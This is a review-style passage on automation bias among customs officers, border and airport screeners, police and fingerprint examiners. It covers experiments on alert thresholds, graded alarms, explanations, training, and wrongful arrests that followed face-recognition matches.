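Best, Dobermann and Hayat (2026), in *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, registered a trial comparing the country's existing risk software with a possible replacement, to run from January to March 2026. Customs would fully inspect about 8,400 randomly selected declarations, including some that the existing software had rated low-risk, without telling the officers the original ratings. This should show how much fraud each system misses, which ordinary records cannot do because officers rarely inspect low-risk goods.

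The trial also assigned 96 customs officers at random, half to see the new software's ratings and detailed warnings and half to work as usual. The registration lists no results. The trial's precision will depend more on the number of officers than on the number of declarations, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between an officer's decisions were 0.05, the 8,400 declarations would provide only as much information as about 1,600 independent ones. The trial could then easily miss an effect as small as the 3.1 percentage points in Madagascar. The inspections will be a reliable standard only if the inspectors report what they find.

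### Advice that fits a stereotype

Even an officer who often overrides risk scores may follow them too readily for some people. In selective adherence, an officer follows advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. If an officer accepts 80% of mistaken high scores for one ethnic group and 40% for another of equal size, the average of 60% does not show that the first group bears most of the harm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in experiments that asked participants to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed predictions of poor performance more readily when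 the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so the participants may have been unusually alert to discrimination. They may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being studied.

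Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret people's equal treatment of algorithms and experts as a lack of evidence for automation bias. This test is narrower than asking whether people adopt a system's errors, because someone who defers too readily to every adviser would show no automation bias on this test but would still repeat the algorithm's mistakes.

Evidence from real decisions is mixed. After the hotline tool was introduced, workers investigated more of the highest-risk calls about both Black and White children, with a slightly larger increase for White children. Cheng and Chouldechova found that case characteristics and exposure to the software fault accounted for the remaining racial gap in investigations. But they cite a Kentucky bail study in which judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Hausman could not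 check for such differences at ICE because his data had no demographic information.

### Blame as a reason to follow the score

An officer can also judge a file correctly and still follow a wrong score, for fear of being blamed for overriding it. If a bad release is ten times as harmful as a needless detention (k = 10), the ideal officer releases anyone whose chance of absconding or committing a serious crime is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If an officer who overrides a detention recommendation expects three times the usual blame when the release goes wrong, k is effectively 30 for that officer, and the cut-off falls to 1 in 31, or about 3%. When the tool recommends detention, that officer will therefore detain people whose risk is between 3% and 9%, whom the ideal officer would release.

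Fear of blame would explain why ICE officers overrode release recommendations freely and detention recommendations almost never. If they detain somebody needlessly, nobody is likely to find out, but they may have to answer for a release that ends in a crime. Officers who followed a release recommendation could at least point to the tool, until the 2017 update removed those recommendations. Hausman did not test this explanation, and officers who favoured detention would have behaved in much the same way.

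Showing officers more evidence could help those who trust a score too much, but it would do little for those who already doubt the score and are afraid to say so. Requiring approval for overrides presumably adds to that fear, although hotline workers still rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels.

Prison staff in Catalonia have a further reason to hesitate before changing a risk score. They use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and they can change its rating if they justify the change. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high score and prosecutors then quoted the original score in parole proceedings to oppose release. Staff who expect this may be reluctant to correct a score, since the correction might not help the prisoner and their signed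 reasons would remain on file if the prisoner reoffended.

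## Face-recognition matches and ranked candidate lists

An officer with a face match can check the system's answer by comparing the two faces, whereas customs and detention officers use scores about things they cannot see. But people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they did no better than students when comparing photographs with other photographs.

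An automated border gate makes a one-to-one comparison between the traveller's face and the passport photograph. A result of "different" is an alert, and a result of "same" means there is no alert. An operator who relies on a wrong result makes an omission error by letting an impostor through, or a commission error by holding up a genuine traveller.

In a one-to-many database search, the match is the alert, and an officer who accepts a wrong match makes a commission error. Some systems return only faces whose similarity scores exceed a threshold, while others always return a ranked list of fixed length. The Italian police system searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026).

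### Why a search produces lookalikes

A larger database makes the wrong candidates more convincing. If strangers' similarity scores follow a normal curve, the highest of 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. The right person's score does not rise as the database grows. If that person is not in the database, a fixed-length list still shows the officer the closest lookalikes among millions.

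A threshold reduces the number of lookalikes but may not remove them. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger in ten million for the person sought. At that rate, a one-to-one check would catch almost every impostor, but a search of ten million faces would return an average of one wrong candidate. If the person sought is in the database half the time, and the software finds them in 90% of those cases, each search returns on average 0.45 right candidates and one wrong one, so only 31% of the candidates are right.

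In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people use such lists. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. In half of the lists, the experimenters replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list.

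The 24 passport officers who routinely checked such lists at work scored 48.1%, and 48 untrained participants scored 47.6%. Always answering "absent" would have scored 50%. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1%. They overlooked the applicant about as often as the others but were less likely to choose a wrong face. Length of service made no difference among either the officers or the examiners.

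People in earlier experiments made errors on about 30% of line-ups, even though each contained ten faces. Part of the difference probably comes from the time between an applicant's two photographs, which averaged about six years for children and adolescents and almost ten for adults. But participants also made many errors on lists that did not include the applicant, which this gap cannot explain. White and colleagues conclude that the software had found faces that were easier to mistake for the applicant's.

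These errors are not evidence of automation bias, because the experimenters shuffled the faces and showed no scores, so participants had no ranking to follow. The results show that the comparison is hard, which gives officers a reason to rely on the ranking when they can see it.

### Checking a pair after the system's verdict

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments, each with 30 students, that simulated the work of a border-gate operator. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. Each pair had a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The table shows how often the students were right.

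| Instruction | Pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair carefully | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Even students who tried to ignore the labels did worse when the labels were wrong. Those who had to check each pair carefully accepted 52% of impostors with a "same" label and 31% of those with an unresolved label. A correct "different" label hardly helped them. These omission errors are a form of automation bias, and the unresolved pairs provide the baseline that many studies lack.

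In the third experiment, every label was correct until the last 70 pairs, and students got feedback during the first 70. Wrong labels then lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for pairs showing the same person and by 39 points for impostor pairs. A good record seems to make a system's rare errors harder to catch, but the 39-point figure is based on only one wrongly labelled impostor pair per student.

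Real gates make a different mix of errors. Fysh and Bindemann cite estimates by Frontex, the European border agency, that gates would accept 0.1% of impostors and reject 5–10% of genuine travellers. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, only about one rejection in 500 is correct, even with a 5% rejection rate for genuine travellers. Operators could therefore start to disregard rejections (the cry-wolf effect) and wave through the rare impostor the gate has caught, while also trusting its acceptances too much.

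Labelling a pair of faces "same" or "different" changes how readily people answer "same". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers and analysed answers from 343, each of whom judged 12 difficult pairs. Some saw no labels. Among the others, half saw each pair labelled "same" and half saw it labelled "different", so the labels carried no information about the faces.

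Volunteers judged 25% of the pairs showing different people to be the same person when the label was "same", compared with 17% when it was "different". For pairs that did show the same person, the figures were 72% and 66%. The criterion for answering "same" was lower with a "same" label (0.05) than with a "different" label (0.27). Sensitivity (d′) was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, a difference well within the margin of error. This doesn't fit Fysh and Bindemann's suggestion that labels might draw attention away from the faces, which should have made people clearly worse at telling faces apart.

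The labels had almost the same effect whether volunteers believed they came from a computer or a person. Like the experiments on judging teachers, this suggests that people defer to earlier verdicts in general, rather than to machines in particular.

People also reject good advice. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed participants the output of a system that was right on every pair of faces, but none matched its accuracy. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Participants were more inclined to answer "match" when they saw only the system's verdict than when they saw a similarity score, though they were equally accurate with either. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, review earlier face-matching experiments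 and report that people who had a system's help did not outperform the system in any of them.

Averages hide large differences between people, however. Kokje and colleagues tested 94 students with an AI system that was right on about 93% of pairs. Working alone, 30 of the students did better than the system, and with its help between 30 and 40 did, depending on what they had heard about its accuracy. These students would have done worse if they had always followed the system.

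Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people who trusted the system more than they trusted another person did better with its help. When a system is accurate, deferring to it more almost always raises a person's score, so the finding does not mean that these people were better at spotting its errors.

In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants sensibly deferred to the system more when they were unsure, but their doubt did not help them tell good advice from bad. When they had guessed at first, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. When they had been "definitely" sure, they switched on 6.7% in both cases. The pairs counted include those on which participants already agreed with the system.

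One reason may be that the same faces are difficult for both people and software. Hua and colleagues assigned the simulated system's errors to pairs that a real algorithm had scored close to its threshold. If such pairs are also hard for people, human reviewers are least reliable on the pairs where the software is most likely to be wrong. The participants in these experiments were students and members of the public, so the results do not show how border officers would respond to a verdict.

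### Scores and criminal records beside the faces

Many search systems display other information alongside the faces. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how two kinds of such information affected 149 American adults recruited online. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance image of a suspect with three candidates, rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect, and then chose one or none. The suspect was never among the candidates.

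In one task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, and in the other they had short biographies. The experimenters assigned the scores and biographies at random.

| Information beside the face | Average similarity (1–7) | Share of those choosing a face |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
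| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores had a moderate effect on similarity ratings (partial η² = 0.10, or about 10% of the variation left after allowing for differences between participants). They had almost no effect on which face participants chose (V = 0.03, where 0 means equal shares). The biographies had a small, statistically uncertain effect on ratings (partial η² = 0.02) but a clear effect on choices (V = 0.38).

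Stewart and Kukucka interpret the ratings as evidence of automation bias. But the candidate with a score of 98 always came first and the one with 84 always came last, so the order could have produced the same ratings. Participants did not choose the highest-scoring candidate more often, so the experiment provides no evidence of automation bias in the decision. With 110 people choosing a face, the results would probably have shown an effect as large as that of the criminal record.

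The effect of the criminal record is contextual bias, in which irrelevant information distorts a comparison. A record may be relevant to whether someone committed a robbery, but it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. If the record influences the comparison and a detective then cites it as further evidence, it is counted twice. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used a single set of faces for each task. All the faces were white in the task with scores and Black in the task with biographies, so race may have contributed to the difference in results. Most participants also failed an attention check.

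Naser and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of similarity percentages. Their 180 untrained participants memorised a face for five seconds, then searched lists of 50 candidates and could compare any of them with the original. Accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who saw percentages, those who saw them but were told to ignore them, and those who saw none. But each combination of screen layout and instructions had only 20 participants, and the analysis did not examine whether people favoured the candidates with the highest percentages.

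### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

The best evidence that experts follow a ranking comes from fingerprint examination. Police software compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list, and an examiner decides whether any candidate matches. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists, with 15 comparisons per list and 55,200 in total. The examiners received the lists as part of their normal casework, according to the fuller report by Dror and Wertheim, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. The researchers included the matching print in some lists and varied its position in the ranking.

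Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. The researchers had set the order themselves, so the prints alone cannot explain the preference. This is automation bias among professionals, and it can lead an examiner to accept a wrong print at the top or overlook the right one further down.

In ordinary casework, the top position is informative, and examiners would be right more often if they used it. But courts treat the examiner's conclusion as a judgement about the prints. If the ranking influenced that judgement, the software and the examiner are not independent sources of evidence. One fingerprint service has considered hiding the scores and shuffling the list because of this concern, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*.

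### Live alerts in the street

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity score exceeds a threshold. An officer compares the two faces, and colleagues in the street may then stop the person. Fussey and Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's trials and published their evaluation in 2019. The researchers could assess 42 of the system's alerts. Officers dismissed 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

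Nobody checked the identity of the people in the 16 dismissed alerts. If all 16 were wrong, officers accepted 14 of 30 wrong alerts, or 47%, excluding the four people they lost. That would show that officers were poor at screening out wrong alerts, but not necessarily that they had automation bias. Eight of the 22 stops found the right person, so stopping everyone whose alert seemed credible was worthwhile if missing a wanted person was about twice as bad as stopping an innocent one. The trials didn't test how officers would have judged the same faces without an alert.

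For the year to September 2025, the force reported 2,077 alerts, only ten of them false, from more than three million faces. At that rate, an officer who approved every alert without looking would be right 99.5% of the time. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether officers still examine the faces, and ten false alerts are too few to measure how often officers catch one. The figures also don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

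### Arrests after a match

Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shop theft he did not commit. A search had matched a surveillance image to his old driving-licence photograph, and the search report carried a warning that the result was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. Detectives showed a line-up that included his photograph to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the surveillance video but had not seen the theft in person.

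The line-up mostly repeated the search, although it looked like independent confirmation. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person who knew the thief only from that video was likely to choose him too. Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. A face-recognition search had led to a line-up, and the victim picked her photograph. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

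In these cases, it is easier to show that detectives skipped procedure than that automation bias was the cause. They could have checked where Williams was at the time of the crime or compared Woodruff with the video before seeking an arrest. They may have failed to do so because they trusted the match, but the record would look the same if they had been hasty or indifferent. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people after face-recognition matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own rules.

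The case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, is closer to automation bias. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked him to the Madrid train bombings after its software proposed his fingerprint as a candidate and trained examiners declared it a match. The official review listed overreliance on the software's candidates among the causes, along with the opinions of other analysts, the prominence of the case and Mayfield's religion. Other examiners had confirmed the match, so requiring two people to verify a result offers little protection if the second already knows what the first decided.

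## How the design of the alert changes deference

Whoever sets up an alert system decides how much evidence triggers an alert, what the officer sees, when the officer sees it and how much work it takes to disagree. Researchers have tested thresholds and location marks on working airport screeners, written details on customs inspectors, and explanations on police officers. Evidence on graded alarms comes mainly from studies of students, and evidence on making people decide before they see the alert comes mostly from laboratories and medicine.

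### Where to set the threshold

Moving a detector's threshold trades misses against false alarms. When threats are rare, this greatly changes the positive predictive value (PPV). The table uses the detector from the 100,000-bag example, with d′ fixed at 2.93 and threats in 100 of the bags.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Threats missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97% | 3 | 14,985 | 0.6% |
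| 5% | 90% | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 27 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 57 | 100 | 30% |

Professional screeners start to dismiss most alarms when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real threats, is around 0.5. To reach even that PPV, a designer would have to let the system miss about 69 of every 100 threats.

A person and a detector working together can miss fewer faults even when the detector itself misses more. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, had 60 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students processed orders while an alarm system checked containers, 30% of which were faulty. They could not inspect the containers themselves, so they had only the alarm to judge by.

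One group of students had an alarm with a low threshold, and another group had an equally sensitive alarm with a higher threshold. The published settings imply that, in every 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, the low-threshold alarm flagged 29 faulty containers and 39 sound ones, while the higher-threshold alarm flagged 23 faulty containers and 11 sound ones. Everyone with the higher threshold made the same number of errors, evidently because they followed the alarm every time. Students with the low threshold responded to only some of their alarms and missed significantly more faulty containers than the other group, although their alarm failed to flag only one in 30.

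If the students had obeyed every alarm, the low threshold would have led to one miss and 39 needless repairs, compared with seven misses and 11 needless repairs for the high threshold. The low threshold is better if a miss is at least five times as bad as a needless repair. But the students lost the same number of points for either error, and because 43% of the low threshold's alarms were correct, they would have lost the fewest points by ignoring them all. A low threshold therefore suits security work only if officers act on its alarms.

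*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reaches the opposite conclusion, based on a 2007 experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft. They complied less as false alarms became more common, but a system with four false alarms for each miss improved their accuracy and tracking. The pilots could probably check the traffic for themselves, as a screener can check the image, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

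The closest test with professional screeners is Hügli and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Screeners complied more when the detector's threshold was higher, but they still found fewer of the difficult explosives than the detector flagged on its own.

### One level of alarm or several

A binary alarm looks the same whether the evidence barely exceeds the threshold or far exceeds it. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has at least one more threshold, so strong evidence produces an "alarm" and weaker evidence produces a "warning".

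Wiczorek and Manzey compared binary alarms with a graded system, which issues both alarms and warnings, in the same simulated plant. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports that participants in that earlier experiment answered about 70% of binary alarms, of which 43% were true. With the graded system, participants answered 99% of the alarms, of which 88% were true, but only 31% of the warnings, of which 29% were true.

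The 2014 paper's own experiment, with 44 students, added a system with two levels of warning. The table compares these systems with the high-threshold alarm from the 2019 paper. The last two columns are estimates. The students could not see the containers, so the estimates assume that the alerts students answered at each level were true as often as the alerts they ignored.

| System | Alerts answered, per 100 containers | Faulty containers missed | Needless repairs |
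|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 |
| Alarm and warning | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 13 | 11 |
| Alarm and two warnings | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 upper warnings, 1 of 34 lower warnings | 10 | 9 |
| Binary, high threshold | 34 of 34 | 7 | 11 |

The reported results fit these estimates. Both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs but not misses, and the high-threshold binary alarm led to the fewest misses. Students treated the lower warnings almost as an all-clear, so the extra level worked much like a higher threshold. But the 2019 paper may not be an independent check, because its settings were the same and the 59 people it analysed could be the earlier 44 plus one new group of 15.

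Graded alarms seem to move the cry-wolf effect from alarms to warnings. In the system with a single warning level, half of the faulty containers produced only a warning, and students ignored most of those. Yet if a miss is ten times as bad as a needless search, an officer with no other evidence should act even on the lower warnings, 18% of which were true. A label that sounds less serious could encourage officers to dismiss these warnings.

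Wiczorek and Manzey also let some participants look at the raw data behind an alert. With that access, the graded system no longer made their decisions more accurate, but it saved them work because they checked 92% of the warnings and only 37% of the alarms. Screeners can always check the image, though an X-ray image is seldom as conclusive as the raw data in that experiment.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested graded alarms on simulated subway baggage images, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. Graduate students worked with a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student judged 100 images with a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a graded one, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Zhou excluded another format, which hid the images the system judged safe, from the accuracy comparison.

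Students using the binary alarm had higher sensitivity (d′) than the system alone at every level of reliability, by about 70% with the 70% reliable system, 41% with the 80% system and 11% with the 90% system. Students using the graded alarm with the 90% system had an average d′ of only 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone and about 2.8 for students using the binary alarm. The two formats did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability.

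Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion when students could have done well by following the system, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At 90% reliability, only about 16 of every 100 images carried one of the two added messages. Students who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and guessed at random on the other 16 images would have reached a d′ of about 2.4. Their actual d′ was 1.87, so they must also have overruled many of the "Danger" and "Safe" messages.

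Each reliability level had only six students, so one or two poor performers could have caused much of the drop. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. The recommendation to use graded alarms with less reliable systems has even weaker support, because it depends on interviews and on trust ratings that did not differ significantly.

Graded alarms would also be much less appealing at a real checkpoint. If the detector in the 100,000-bag example had thresholds at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, 93% of the alarms above the upper threshold would still be false. Only about one in 230 of the warnings between the two thresholds would be true, so screeners would have little reason to look closely at them. The student pilots likewise did no better with three levels of alert than with two.

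### Marking a place or labelling the whole image

A frame around the object that triggered the alarm lets the officer check it quickly, but a frame around the wrong object may make a threat elsewhere in the image easier to miss. A message about the whole image avoids this problem but leaves the officer to search for whatever the system detected.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested messages without frames in four experiments with a total of 152 students, who searched mammograms for cancer. The system flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so only 18% of its alerts were true. Students still missed more cancers when the system failed to flag them, and raised more false alarms when it flagged healthy images. Frames therefore cannot be the only reason people follow a system's errors. The experiments did not compare the two formats, so they do not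 show which does less harm.

Students also missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and appeared only on suspicious images. In two of the experiments, all the other images carried a message that cancer was absent or unlikely, which may have given students a reason to stop searching. On this evidence, a baggage system should leave unflagged images blank instead of labeling them safe. Definite wording is harder to recommend when most alarms are false, because officers may come to distrust it. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly after hearing that the system was less accurate.

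### Deciding before seeing the alert

Designers can withhold the alert until the officer has searched the image and reached a decision. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before they can accept advice. The delay prevents a frame on the image from cutting the search short, and it requires the officer to find grounds for a decision other than the system's verdict.

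In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared showing marks together with a mammogram and showing them only after participants had searched it. Searching first reduced misses overall without increasing false alarms. In another experiment, few participants chose to see the marks when they were optional. Making an aid optional may therefore prevent some of its harm only because people stop using it. Rieger and Manzey's experiments on time pressure also support giving advice late.

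*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to interpret a mammogram before seeing the software's marks. The review also describes a study by Freer and Ulissey (2001) in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. The number of cancers found still rose by 19.5% after the software's introduction, while the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Software can evidently be of great benefit even when people reject nearly all of its marks, provided that they examine the marks first.

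Deciding first is less suited to correcting disuse. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people who had answered first kept about half of their wrong answers even when the system was right. Screeners who already dismiss many true alarms might dismiss more of them after first answering "harmless". The extra step also takes time, and screeners have little of it. A short delay before the frame appears might preserve some of the benefit, but the experiments with professional screeners did not test one.

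### When an explanation helps

An explanation can help officers tell true alerts from false ones only if they find it more convincing when the alert is true. Suppose that 30% of alerts are true, and that officers find the explanation convincing for 80% of true alerts and 40% of false ones. A convincing explanation then doubles the odds that the alert is true, raising the probability from 30% to 46%. If explanations are equally convincing for true and false alerts, the probability stays at 30%, but officers may accept more alerts anyway.

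*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) cites one study in which explanations helped people notice an algorithm's mistakes and another in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, conducted in 2021, 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects in each case. A simulated AI system recommended either the place that police experience favoured or the other one, and gave some officers a short reason. In the robbery, for example, it recommended a place near the motorway because robbers often flee that way.

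Officers trusted a recommendation more when it agreed with police experience, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations raised trust by only 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, but their evidence is inconclusive. An officer who followed a recommendation to go to the expected place might have gone there anyway. The researchers could have estimated how often this happened from a group that received no recommendation, but they left that group out of the analysis. They also did not score either place as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped officers reject bad advice.

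*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested how text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system affected trust and the quality of decisions among retired police officers and lay people. The combined version made the retired officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions, and no version helped people trust the system to an appropriate degree.

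The customs trial in Madagascar had a better result, but only for comments with specific figures. An inspector can check a price against an invoice, while a general statement about how robbers flee does not help an officer judge whether a particular robber fled that way. The trial did not measure how often inspectors followed wrong comments, so it is still unclear whether explanations reduce automation bias or only make good advice more useful.

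### How much work it takes to disagree

Disagreeing with an alert often takes more work than agreeing, as it does for ICE officers and child-abuse hotline workers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. They checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Half the participants could simply reject a figure, while the other half also had to type in the correct one.

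Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones. They were correct on 68% of the figures, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have changed how much evidence people needed before disagreeing, and there was no sign that it made them worse at recognising errors. The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it does not show how many errors people would have made alone.

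Designers could use this effect to increase or reduce deference. If screeners had to give a reason for dismissing an alarm, they would probably accept more alarms, both true and false. That could be worthwhile for explosives, where they dismiss too many alarms. In the 2025 screener experiment, rejecting a bag took slightly more work because participants first had to click on a suspicious object. At ICE, officers have to justify a release in writing when the tool recommends detention, which makes needless detention the easier choice.

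Reducing the work would not help people who cannot recognise the error. Participants in the annotation experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Participants were also no more careful when the first three suggestions were all wrong than when they were all right.

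Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody creates work for themselves by disagreeing. Airports already divide the work this way, since a colleague does the secondary search, but a long queue for that search still gives the screener a reason to let a bag through.

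## Training, experience and accountability

An airport that cannot redesign its alerts can still change how its officers use them. It can tell officers that the system makes mistakes, let them experience those mistakes in training, give them feedback on their own decisions, or hold them accountable for the results. The evidence for each measure differs, and a measure that reduces commission errors may not reduce omission errors.

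### Telling people that the system errs

In their 2020 baggage experiment with 120 psychology students, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested whether explaining why an aid fails helps its users. The students searched 256 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or knife, with an aid that was right on either 72% or 91% of them. All the students learned that the aid could be wrong, and half also read that it may mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike.

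The explanation did not improve detection and had no significant effect on compliance, reliance or trust. It did slow the students, who took 1.59 seconds instead of 1.37 to report a weapon. On images without a weapon, those with the less reliable aid took 4.5 seconds instead of 3.5.

One reason may be that the students already underestimated the aid's reliability. They put it at about 71% for the better aid and about 62% for the worse one. Reminding such people again that the aid makes mistakes does not help them tell which alarms are wrong.

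Students found the false alarms harder to identify when they looked plausible. For half of the students, the false alarms marked objects that resembled a weapon, and for the other half they marked objects that clearly did not. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.14 with plausible false alarms and 2.57 with implausible ones, while compliance was 79% and 70% respectively. (The compliance result is reversed in the paper's abstract.) The 9-point gap in overall compliance is large given that only about a fifth of all alarms were false. If both groups accepted true alarms equally often, students accepted plausible false alarms about 50 percentage points more often than implausible ones.

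Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that a more capable detector could make its users perform worse, because if it no longer marks objects that look nothing like a weapon, its remaining false alarms will be convincing.

A different kind of warning, which explained the errors people make with automated aids, had some success in the late 1990s. In a second experiment in the NASA report, Skitka had 144 students do the simulated flight task, alone or in pairs, with an aid that gave six wrong recommendations and missed six events. Students told that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 wrong recommendations, and those told that they must check it followed 3.31. A third group was also told that they must check it, and was taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. This group followed an average of 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the others.

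The description did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all groups. A wrong recommendation can remind people of the warning, but nothing on the screen prompts them when the aid misses something. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation nor adding a second person affected either type of error, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve.

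A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the best-informed students made a third fewer commission errors than those who had learned only that they could check. They still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations.

### Letting people experience the errors

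In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people that an automated aid might fail with letting them experience its failures. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and analysed the results of 23. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis, and the students could check both against the instruments. All the students were warned that the aid might fail, and for half of them it also missed two of ten faults during training.

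In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses during training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had evidently learned about as much from a single miss as the second had from the training. The advantage of the training is that students experience their first miss where it harms nobody. With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute to chance.

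The training did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who followed it had checked about half of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who rejected it had checked 89%. But one in five of those who followed the diagnosis had just looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so more checking would not have prevented their error.

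Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which they had the aid give false diagnoses during training. Participants then checked its diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn about the particular kind of error they have met, so a course would have to include every kind that officers need to catch.

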